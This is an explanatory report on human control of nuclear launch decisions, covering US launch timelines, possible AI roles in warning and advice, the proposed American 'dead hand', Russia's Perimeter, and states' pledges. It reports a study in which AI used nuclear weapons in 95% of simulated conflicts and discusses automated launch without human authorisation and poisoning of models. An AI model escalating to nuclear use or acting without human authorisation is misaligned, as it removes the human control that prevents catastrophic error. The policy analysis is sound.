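# Human control of nuclear launch decisions: AI, hypersonic missiles and the talks among states

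## How a nuclear launch is decided and where AI could enter

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Each state needs a way to detect an attack, decide whether to answer it with nuclear weapons, and get the order to the crews who would fire them. Specialists call the sensors, networks, procedures and people that do this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Armed forces are bringing artificial intelligence into much of their other work, and officers, scholars and diplomats disagree about how far it should be used in NC3.

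Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is a patchwork of systems. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts more than 100 in the US Air Force alone. They must meet two conflicting demands, which Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of the American system and its modernisation, describes as the "always/never" rule: the weapons must always work as the president orders, and must never work without that order. Speed helps meet the first demand, while locks, double checks and delay help meet the second.

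The launch process described below is the American one, because the United States has published and declassified far more about its procedures than other nuclear-armed states have. Its exact procedures are still secret, and the minute-by-minute figures are reconstructions.

### From satellite to silo

A ballistic missile is easiest to see from space in the first few minutes of flight, before its engines burn out and it coasts. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) puts the first detection at one minute after launch, when an infrared satellite picks up the hot exhaust plume. Blair had first-hand experience of the last step in the process, having sat in an underground launch centre in Montana in 1973, keys out, waiting for an order that never came.

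The satellite data go at once to warning teams at several headquarters, the most important being NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. A declassified 2011 Strategic Command instruction, examined in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, gives such teams three jobs. They detect launches against a background of aurora, solar glare and interference, work out whether the missile threatens anything the United States defends (called discrimination), and notify the command centres. The drafters accepted that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles in a regional war, they preferred a fast warning and tolerated more false ones, but for an attack on North America they wanted the warning to be unambiguous.

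By minute four, the teams must rate their confidence that the threat is real as none, medium or high. A medium or high rating triggers a call to the president.

US procedure calls for confirming an attack with two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested. Analysts also weigh the international situation, and these checks have so far stopped every false alarm before it became a presidential decision. But the long-range radars, in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain, detect the missiles only in mid-flight, between minutes 10 and 15 on Blair's timeline, and the president's briefing starts at minute nine. A president could therefore begin deliberating with only infrared evidence,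 and the radar data would arrive during the conversation.

That conversation is a conference over secure voice or video links. Hays describes a series of these conferences: one to judge the warning data, another to coordinate the response once the signs of attack grow stronger, and a last one to oversee the order. Most never involve the president. When one does, senior advisers join if they can connect in time, but in real events and exercises they sometimes fail to. An officer then has about a minute to describe the threat, the options and their consequences. In October 2019 Blair identified that officer as the head of Strategic Command, but in January 2020 as the Pentagon's duty officer, which suggests that outsiders have to infer much of the process.

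The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the "football", a suitcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president can pick one of those plans or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command for an alternative, and does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress.

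The Pentagon's war room then asks the president to prove their identity with a code from a card. This is not a launch code. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wrote that the codes that make an order valid have always stayed in military hands. The war room turns the decision into a message about half as long as a tweet, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that unlock the missiles and prove the order genuine. The message goes out by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water.

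The crews compare the message with their sealed codes. No officer can launch a missile alone. The National Park Service describes Cold War Minuteman bunkers where two officers had to turn their keys at the same time, on switches 12 feet apart. A second "vote" also had to arrive from another launch centre or an aircraft. Nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile once it is in flight.

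### The time budget

Decision time is the time a leader has to deliberate after detection and assessment and before the last moment at which crews can still carry out an order. In Blair's timeline for an intercontinental missile, the first warheads could land at minute 27. Detection, assessment and briefing take the first 10 minutes. Another 10 are needed to authenticate, send and check the order and then fire the silo missiles in a five-minute salvo, so the leader has seven minutes to decide.

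Missiles from submarines near the coast fly for only 10 to 15 minutes. At Blair's pace, the briefing would end 10 minutes after launch, which is five minutes before impact for the longest of these flights and at impact for the shortest. *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, gives a similar timeline in a scenario that assumes a better warning system than the one then in service. Sensors identify Washington as a target at minute five, and the warheads arrive at minute 10. The silos in the middle of the country are not hit until minute 30, so the deadline for a decision depends on how long the president can expect to survive.

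| | Intercontinental missile (Blair) | Submarine missile aimed at Washington (1981 scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| First warheads land | minute 27 | minute 10 |
| Leader knows of the attack | minute 10 | minute 5 |
| Sending and carrying out the order | 10 minutes | can follow the impact |
| Left for the decision | 7 minutes | 5 minutes at most |

Other estimates of the president's decision time in the intercontinental case vary. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows "at best 2-3 minutes". *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives fewer than 10 minutes, after a briefing of under a minute. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated five to 10 minutes once radar had shown where the warheads would fall. An analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 18 to 28 minutes, but this covers both warning and decision and subtracts only the launch procedure. The shorter estimates differ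 mainly in how much time they allow for checking the alarm and launching the missiles. None is official for today's system. On Blair's figures, a president who insisted on radar confirmation before considering a response would have two to seven minutes.

These calculations all assume ordinary ballistic missile flights. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory flies a flatter, shorter and quicker path than its most energy-efficient arc. A hypersonic glide vehicle carries a warhead and is boosted by a rocket to more than five times the speed of sound, then glides and manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere. A hypersonic cruise missile reaches similar speeds with an air-breathing engine and stays in the atmosphere throughout its flight. How these weapons change the time available for a decision depends on how far they fly and when sensors first detect them.

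### Launch on warning and the second strike

The seven-minute deadline applies to missiles in silos, which cannot move and may be destroyed if the president waits. Launch on warning means firing them on the basis of sensor reports, before any warhead has landed. Lewis calls this "launch under attack", but Hays uses that term for firing after the first detonations. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) include a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that described firing on warning as the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles. The option entered the US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

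A state with second-strike capability has less need to launch on warning, because some of its forces can retaliate after an attack. For the United States, those are mainly submarines at sea. The Congressional Research Service (2018) points out that a president could choose to delay the response, because submarines are likely to survive and bombers can leave their bases early. Chambers and colleagues write that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and that the pressure to use it would be high only in a massive strike on US nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed. They also dispute that the decision follows a simple sequence of steps. In their account, leaders go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, often over hours or days, and an order to fire is a possible outcome but not the default one.

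Blair accepted that the submarines would survive but doubted that anyone would be left to command them. He expected the command network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, so a president in a crisis might feel pressure to launch while it still worked. Chambers and colleagues accept that this could happen and recommend making the network sturdier, but they consider the attack that would trigger it extremely unlikely. The disagreement is hard for outsiders to settle because the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only once the attack was over.

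### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases used in discussions of automation come from the debate on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the usual definition to the US Defense Department in 2012. A human is in the loop when the system must have "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human on the loop can stop the system, but the system can act without that person's permission. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts without supervision.

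The difference matters most when time is short, because a weapon with a human on the loop fires if that person hesitates, while one with a human in the loop does not fire until that person approves.

The 2012 wording concerns the engagement of targets. It does not cover earlier steps, in which a person or a machine decides whether an infrared signal is a missile, or which three options a president sees first. A state could keep a human in the loop for the launch and let software handle every step before it. Many states' pledges use the broader phrase "human control", which has no agreed definition, so its meaning depends on which actions a given text covers.

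### Where AI could enter

Automation in NC3 is decades old, and most of it follows rules that an engineer wrote. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, for example, sensor reports travel over a fast link and a slower backup, and software deletes the second copy when it arrives. Trained models instead derive patterns from large sets of examples, and no engineer can read the resulting rules line by line. Generative models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained models that produce new text or images.

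The United States already uses rule-based AI at several points, for instance to combine data from different command centres for early warning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which draws on a workshop of 30 specialists. The participants thought the government was probably exploring machine learning as well, but could not tell whether it was considering generative models.

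Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote the same year that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Part of the conflict disappears if "AI" means only trained models, but part remains because Strategic Command has at least stated an intent to use them. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then its head, told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of opportunities to adopt them in the nuclear systems architecture.

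AI could enter earliest in sensor processing, during the first four minutes of Blair's timeline. Software at this stage has to tell real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and signals that an intruder has planted. The job is growing because new constellations of small satellites supply more data of uneven quality. Many of these satellites have not gone through the formal certification for nuclear use that the older warning satellites did, and Hays treats how much weight their data should get as an open question.

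The next step, which lasts until about minute 10, is to assess whether this is an attack, how large it is and what it is aimed at. In Hays's account, the hope is that clearer warning data would allow time for longer conferences with more people on the line. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop expected the opposite, that quick machine analysis would encourage quick decisions and so cancel out the time it saved. The workshop's report calls the assumed gains in time and stability untested, which seems right, since neither effect has been measured.

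Staff plan most options before a crisis, when they prepare the book of war plans, but some planning also happens in the minutes when the president chooses. AI could adapt a plan to events faster than staff can. The workshop put planning and decision support among the higher-risk uses because a model needs data that match reality, and there is little data on how an adversary behaves in a nuclear war.

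Every stage of the chain depends on communications and cybersecurity. An AI model might verify who sent a message, detect an intrusion, or keep links working under jamming. The model would also be a new target for attackers, who could poison its training data or craft inputs that fool it.

Execution is the last step, starting at minute 17. Many US warheads carry electronic locks designed to slow a launch and allow a final human check, and software built for speed works against that purpose. A system that sent the order or fired the missiles without a person's authorisation would be the clearest case of taking the human out of the loop.

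Some AI will affect nuclear decisions without entering NC3. Shanahan worries about intelligence tools, conventional sensors and language models in ordinary staff work, whose output feeds into the information leaders receive. A president might not know that a model had shaped that information. Workshop participants agreed that using AI for maintenance and logistics poses little risk and could help.

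Four positions on what should follow have taken shape:

- Automate retaliation, so that an attack which kills the leaders or cuts their communications still meets a response.
- Let AI inform a human who makes the decision.
- Extend human control to warning and advice, because they steer the decision.
- Give leaders more time, through changes to forces and doctrine, so that nobody needs a machine's speed.

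## The case for automating retaliation

The argument for automation begins with a subtraction:

decision time = flight time − detection and assessment − transmission and execution

On Blair's figures for an intercontinental missile, the president would have 27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes to decide. If the flight took 15 minutes and the other steps still took 20, the first warheads would land five minutes before the crews could finish firing, even if the president decided instantly.

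A state that expects to run out of time to respond to an attack can automate its warning system to assess threats faster. It can authorize an officer in advance to order retaliation without waiting for the leader. Or it can automate the response itself, so that nobody has to make a decision during the attack.

A state with second-strike capability is under less pressure to decide quickly, but only if someone with the authority to order retaliation survives the attack. Advocates propose automation to deal with both the shortage of time and the loss of leaders, but a system that solves one problem may do little for the other.

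Delegating launch authority is the older American way to allow retaliation if the country's leaders are killed. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s military commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair presumed that these arrangements still applied when he wrote.

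### The American "dead hand" proposal

The best-known argument for automating the response is in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They point out that Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, while missiles need half an hour or less. They expect newer weapons to shorten the time again, and quote an engineer at the research organisation RAND who gives perhaps six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile, depending on the launcher's distance. They also worry that radar may miss stealthy cruise missiles, a few of which could knock out command posts or communication links before the main attack.

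They consider three options that need no AI. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries to put them under the same time pressure and give them a reason to negotiate, although any agreement would fail if one power refused.

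Their fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would approve responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin stress that this goes well beyond a switch that fires when the leaders die, because "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment". They are less committed to it than their title suggests, writing that AI is no panacea and that they mainly want the shrinking decision time to be taken seriously, whichever option the country chooses.

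*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in 2024, sets out the idea in more detail. After an election, the new president would go through a range of possible first strikes with advisers and pick a response to each. The system would store these choices and could run in two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster than today's equipment and show the president the stored response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise the launch without asking the president. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary that it was on.

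The strongest argument for automating retaliation is that a choice made in peacetime, with time to ask questions, ought to be better than one made under attack. A president now has to choose within minutes, probably while being rushed to a bunker or an aircraft, and has never practised, because presidents do not take part in the regular exercises.

### Perimeter

Both sides of this debate treat the Soviet-built system Perimeter, which many writers call Dead Hand, as the precedent. The Russian defence ministry dates its introduction to 1986, and the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty (Ryabikhin, 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). Russia has published almost nothing about how it works.

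Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the most careful reconstruction, which rests largely on memoirs, interviews and a few Soviet documents. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. In peacetime the launch equipment physically cannot carry out an order.
2. When the warning system reports an attack, the leaders confer and can send a "preliminary command". This opens the channels that a launch order would use, but does not order a launch.
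3. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally in the form of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
4. If the leaders are still alive, they decide whether to retaliate, and they may decide not to.
5. If they are not, a reserve command post can issue the order, provided it has confirmed the explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
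6. Perimeter's command missiles take off and broadcast the order straight to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

The disagreement is about step five. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told American interviewers in 1992 that no one needed to push a button. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command missiles (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin answered that it was switched off and would be switched on only in a crisis.

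A year later, Blair described a version in which a small team carried out mechanical procedures and machines did the rest. He based it on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on a test that US intelligence tracked on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a heavy intercontinental missile, which left its silo for a target area in Kamchatka. The Independent reported that the consensus among other specialists at the time was that his theory was unlikely but not impossible.

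Later accounts give the crew a larger role. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News in 2009 that the officers in the bunker were a "human firewall" with criteria to apply. He said people who had studied the question disagreed about whether officers drilled to follow orders would stop to think. In a *Wired* account that IEEE Spectrum quotes, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty, possibly a minister sent down during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

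A Soviet document from 1985 suggests that the retaliation system was not fully automated. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated system, to be switched on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary", had not received enough attention. Podvig, who published the document on the website of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, concludes that the leadership never backed the idea and the system never ran that way. Belyakov made his complaint the year after the test that Blair described, so that test probably did not show a fully automatic system. Korobushin's account deserves weight because he had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, but the record of it is a summary from notes of a conversation of about an hour. The documents seem to be better evidence, though they don't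 show how free the crew would be to refuse or whether Russia has since changed the arrangement. Ryabikhin mentions a report that the system now runs on AI software, but says it is unconfirmed.

Hoffman also disputes the usual idea of what Perimeter was for, arguing that the Soviet Union built it to take pressure off its ageing leaders. He reasons that, knowing retaliation would follow even their deaths, they could wait to see whether an alarm was real. That fits Podvig's sequence, in which the leaders can send the preliminary command early and then wait for explosions. It also fits the secrecy, since a system meant mainly to frighten the Americans would have needed an announcement. Lowther and McGiffin write that an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose, but in automatic mode theirs would fire sooner than Perimeter, while the incoming weapons were still in flight.

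### A threat that needs no nerve

A second argument for automation is that it can make the threat of retaliation more credible. Nuclear war against another nuclear power would be close to suicide, so an adversary may doubt a leader's threat to wage it. A computer would not hesitate unless someone programmed it to. Theorists of deterrence compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it.

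Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people respond this way in *Delegating Destruction*, which appeared as a preprint in May 2025 under the title *Out of the Loop Again*. Their British respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

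The researchers ran the experiment three times, first with 800 members of the public in September 2023. In February 2024 they ran it with about 1,060 more, using softer wording that no longer spelled out that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024 they ran it with 117 members of the UK Parliament. Because that sample was small, each MP saw both versions, in random order.

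| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry it out | up 12.3 points | up | no difference (about 39% either way) |
| Willingness to back down | 20% "strongly opposed" defying Russia, against 10.9% | same direction, not significant | support for defying Russia down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | up over 13 points | up | no significant difference |

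Oddly, the MPs became less willing to defy Russia without becoming more convinced that it would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the other side's decision-maker, or that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are possible, but they differ from the steering-wheel mechanism, which works by changing what the other driver believes. The public samples support that mechanism better, though even in the first, between 42% and 47% favoured defying the threat.

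In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article from August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest and discuss a problem that the experiment assumed did not exist. Nobody can easily verify that a state has automated its launches, because it would not share the code with an enemy who might find a flaw in it. If automation helps a state to coerce others, states also have a reason to pretend they have automated. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that an adversary only has to think the claim might be true. That may be right, but if a bluff works nearly as well as the real system, a state has much less reason to build the system.

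The experiment also tested a different threat from the threat of retaliation that Lowther and McGiffin want to make. In the scenario, Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons first to protect a conquest, which is the least credible kind of nuclear threat. Even scholars who doubt that nuclear blackmail works mostly accept that a state would answer a nuclear attack on its own territory. Automation therefore has less credibility to add to a threat of retaliation, and the study did not measure whether it adds any.

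### Who needs it

The United States is under much less pressure to decide quickly because it has submarines at sea. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, argued on *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, that removing the human would add a lot of risk for little benefit to the United States, which has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and trusts its crews to follow orders. He thought an automated system "might actually be preferable" for Russia, because its leaders have less confidence in their personnel and in how the chain of command would hold up after a strike on Moscow.

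Other weak states could reason the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect automated launch to appeal to states that are losing ground, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect it to appeal also to governments that distrust their own armed forces. They recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest remedy, because a state that can absorb an attack has less reason to automate launch for its own defence.

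This all depends on submarines staying hidden. McGuire doubts they will, because AI is getting so good at picking faint signals out of noise, and he would not count on it even for the next five to 10 years. His fellow guest Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, does not think detection on this scale is close. If McGuire is right, the American case for automation gets stronger, and so does the case for mobile missiles and tougher communications.

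Firing back sooner does not stop warheads already in flight, so an automated response would save American lives only by deterring the attack, which submarines are also meant to do. This weakens Lowther and McGiffin's objection to relying on a second strike, which is that many Americans would die first. An automated response also would not work against a stealthy missile that sensors fail to detect, unless it had a trigger like Perimeter's, which responds to explosions.

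### False alarms and the proponents' replies

People have so far caught the false alarms, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when satellites reported American missiles. A machine in automatic mode would leave no one to catch them, and the launch would be irreversible. RAND lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. According to Podvig, though, Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions on the ground, which a satellite glitch cannot produce. The proposed American system would drop that safeguard to save time. It would also be switched on during a crisis, when a false alarm is most likely to look real.

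*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the 2019 article as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin reply that they oppose using a general AI and that their system would only carry out decisions the president had already made. Several algorithms of different design would check each reading, and a human would step in if they did not all agree. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the United States has had about three dozen accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950 but no accidental nuclear explosion, because engineers built in redundant safety features.

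Requiring the algorithms to agree would catch errors specific to one of them, but not a bad signal that causes all of them to err. The radar check is meant to catch that. An automatic system could also wait for radar, since it doesn't need the president's seven minutes to decide, but the reason for having it is missiles with short flight times, which leave less time to wait. The record on accidents is only partly reassuring, because a bomb's safety features just have to prevent an explosion, whereas an automatic retaliation system must also fire reliably when an attack is real.

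Even if the president chose the responses in advance, the machine would still have to determine whether an attack was happening and which of the president's scenarios it most resembled. A real attack might resemble none of them. The purpose of the briefing and conference calls is to make these judgments.

Leaders may also be able to gain time without automating the decision. Korobushin said that the Soviet system needed 13 seconds to send an order from Moscow to every launch site and that the silos could fire within 60 seconds. At those speeds, leaders could wait for radar confirmation, about 14 minutes before impact, and still have more than 10 minutes to decide. Podvig doubts that the Soviet Union ever relied on firing before impact, but Korobushin's figures show how much time faster transmission can save. Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode would also leave the order to the president, while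 keeping the faster warning and the choices made in peacetime.

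## The case for AI that informs and a human who decides

American officials say they want something close to the manual mode that Lowther and McGiffin describe, in which software speeds up the warning and the president still gives the order. In his 2025 statement to the Senate, which Hays quotes, General Cotton said AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He also promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

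People who hold this view expect AI to detect an attack earlier, discard false alarms faster and lay out the options sooner. The president would then have more time to think and better advice.

### How many minutes software could save

Faster assessment would give the leader more time to decide. On Blair's timeline, software that rated the threat as soon as the satellite data arrived, at minute one instead of minute four, would save at most three minutes, giving the president up to 10 minutes instead of seven. Most of the five minutes between the rating and the briefing is probably spent getting people onto the call, which better software would shorten only a little. If it somehow eliminated all five minutes as well, the president would have 15 minutes.

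Three extra minutes would matter more against a missile from a nearby submarine. With them, the briefing would end three to eight minutes before impact, instead of five at most.

Software cannot make the radars detect a missile sooner, so AI would gain no time for a president who insisted on radar confirmation. During any minutes that AI saved before the radar data arrived, the president would have only infrared evidence. Hays seems to have this danger in mind when he recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed, because speeding up the process with automation could bypass the sensors needed to corroborate an alarm.

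The case for using AI as a filter is stronger. Software has screened warning data since the Cold War. The first American early-warning radars used automated processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered returns, and by the 1970s infrared satellites were identifying missile plumes automatically. According to Hays, the US military is now exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter. Models for this task can be trained on real examples, because satellites have observed missile tests and space launches for decades.

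Any filter can produce fewer false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but it will then miss more real launches. AI helps only if it is better at telling real launches from false alarms. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it is, since even the rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified.

The president also might not get the time that AI saved, a doubt shared by some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop. Cotton spoke of AI that would "accelerate" human decisions, which would not necessarily give the president longer to deliberate. Hays raises a similar worry about allies. The United States and South Korea have a standing group for consulting on nuclear deterrence, and faster sensing and assessment could leave less time for the discussion that such groups exist to allow.

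AI might be more useful to a president who is willing to wait. Hays suggests that after a first strike, it could combine satellite, radar and signals intelligence to estimate quickly which American forces had survived. A president who expected to have that estimate and trusted communications to last would have less reason to fire before impact. Hays also warns that an adversary could manipulate the data and that commanders might not be able to see how the software reached its estimate.

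### Forecasting the adversary

Another version of the case is that AI could improve the advice given to the human who decides. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that American planners should use AI to predict how an enemy would react to each course of action. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. He rules out letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons and warns that greatly accelerating nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good.

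Peters imagines a war with China in which the United States considers destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model trained on Chinese decision-making would draw on profiles of individual leaders, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. It might then give these forecasts:

| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
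| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the output. In a second example, China has already used a nuclear weapon and the president has ordered a nuclear reply that does not escalate the war. The commander asks the model which strike would most likely end the fighting and which would most risk a full-scale nuclear response. In both examples, the forecast is one input among several.

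Peters concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's behaviour better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. The argument depends on AI predicting better, which is very hard to test. To check a forecast of 10%, an analyst needs many similar cases in which to count how often the event happened, and no nuclear-armed state has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another. Analysts could score a model on conventional crises, but a model that did well on those might not do well on nuclear ones. Human experts' forecasts are hard to test for the same reason, but a figure like 68% looks as if someone had measured it, and people may accept a machine's output without enough checking.

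Peters mentions a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. He treats the result as a reason to keep the decision with people, but it is also relevant to how much they should trust such a model's advice.

This kind of advice would suit the crisis that Chambers and colleagues describe, in which leaders weigh their options over hours or days. It would do little for a president with seven minutes to decide, except by improving the war plans staff had prepared beforehand.

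### Current use in nuclear systems

AI seems to play only a small part in American nuclear decisions so far. Hays wrote in January 2026 that Strategic Command had begun exploring how AI could speed up human decisions, but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of NC3. He attributed this partly to prudence and partly to ambivalence.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks, came to a similar view when War on the Rocks (2026) asked them to revisit the subject. They said the Pentagon was concentrating its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat". The Pentagon had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Their only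 nuclear example was cybersecurity for NC3.

Most of the other work that Hays describes is preparation, or belongs to conventional forces:

- The satellites due to replace the military's most secure communications satellites by the 2030s have a modular design that should make it easier to add AI later.
- The Pentagon's main project for linking sensors, weapons and command posts uses AI to combine data. It is meant for conventional operations, but Hays considers its tools directly relevant to NC3.
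- The Air Force's battle management system uses AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. The Air Force has not formally brought it into nuclear operations.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software agents that defend networks without waiting for instructions. It has also worked on ways to certify how an autonomous system will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

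Conventional and nuclear systems overlap. Hays points out that the secure communications satellites now in orbit have nuclear certification but mostly carry conventional traffic. AI that the armed forces adopt for conventional war could therefore end up in systems that nuclear forces also use, without anyone deciding to put it in NC3.

The Pentagon is also under orders to move fast. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "speed wins". In June a presidential memorandum gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. As Basumallik and colleagues describe them, neither document is specifically about nuclear weapons.

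Much less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states. The report that Russia's Perimeter now runs on AI software is unconfirmed. When War on the Rocks asked how far other nuclear powers had gone, Scharre and Depp began with what governments had promised. They called China's 2024 agreement with the United States a valuable first step. But outsiders can't tell from a promise to keep people in control what software a state uses to process its radar data, or whether a model helps write its leaders' briefings.

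### What governments have pledged

In January 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". All five nuclear-weapon states have since made some pledge of human control, as have India and Pakistan. News India Times (2026) reported India's October 2026 statement. The Arms Control Association, which has collected the texts of the pledges, lists nothing from Israel or North Korea.

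| Text | Date | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Political control of the weapons, whatever AI is used in strategic systems |
| Joint US, UK and French paper | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" | Decisions on nuclear use, and the critical steps before and after them |
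| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" | The president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, and the critical steps before and after them |
| US-China statement | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China's arms control white paper | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | "Relevant" weapons systems, with no mention of warning or advice |
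| India, Conference on Disarmament | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| US national report | May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, and informing and executing them |
| French national report | 2026 | Refers back to the August 2022 pledge | As in the joint paper |
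| Russian national report | 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, with no particular action named except oversight by the top leadership |
| India, UN disarmament committee | October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan, reply to UN resolution 79/239 | After the 2024 resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

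The three national reports were written for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation.

The pledges differ mainly in whether they cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons or also "all actions critical to informing and executing" it. Suppose a model rates an incoming attack as certain and picks the three options the president sees, with no officer checking either step, and the president then chooses one. This would satisfy the US-China statement and India's October statement, because a human made the decision. It would break the joint paper's pledge if rating the attack and selecting the options count as "critical".

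The wider wording is also loose enough that an officer who glanced at the model's rating and passed it on might count as "human involvement". The American text has changed slightly. The 2022 review required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision, while the 2026 report says there will be one "in all cases" but drops the reference to actions. A strict reading of the new text would require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president. Officials may not have intended to change the policy, and the Arms Control Association treats the new text as reaffirming it.

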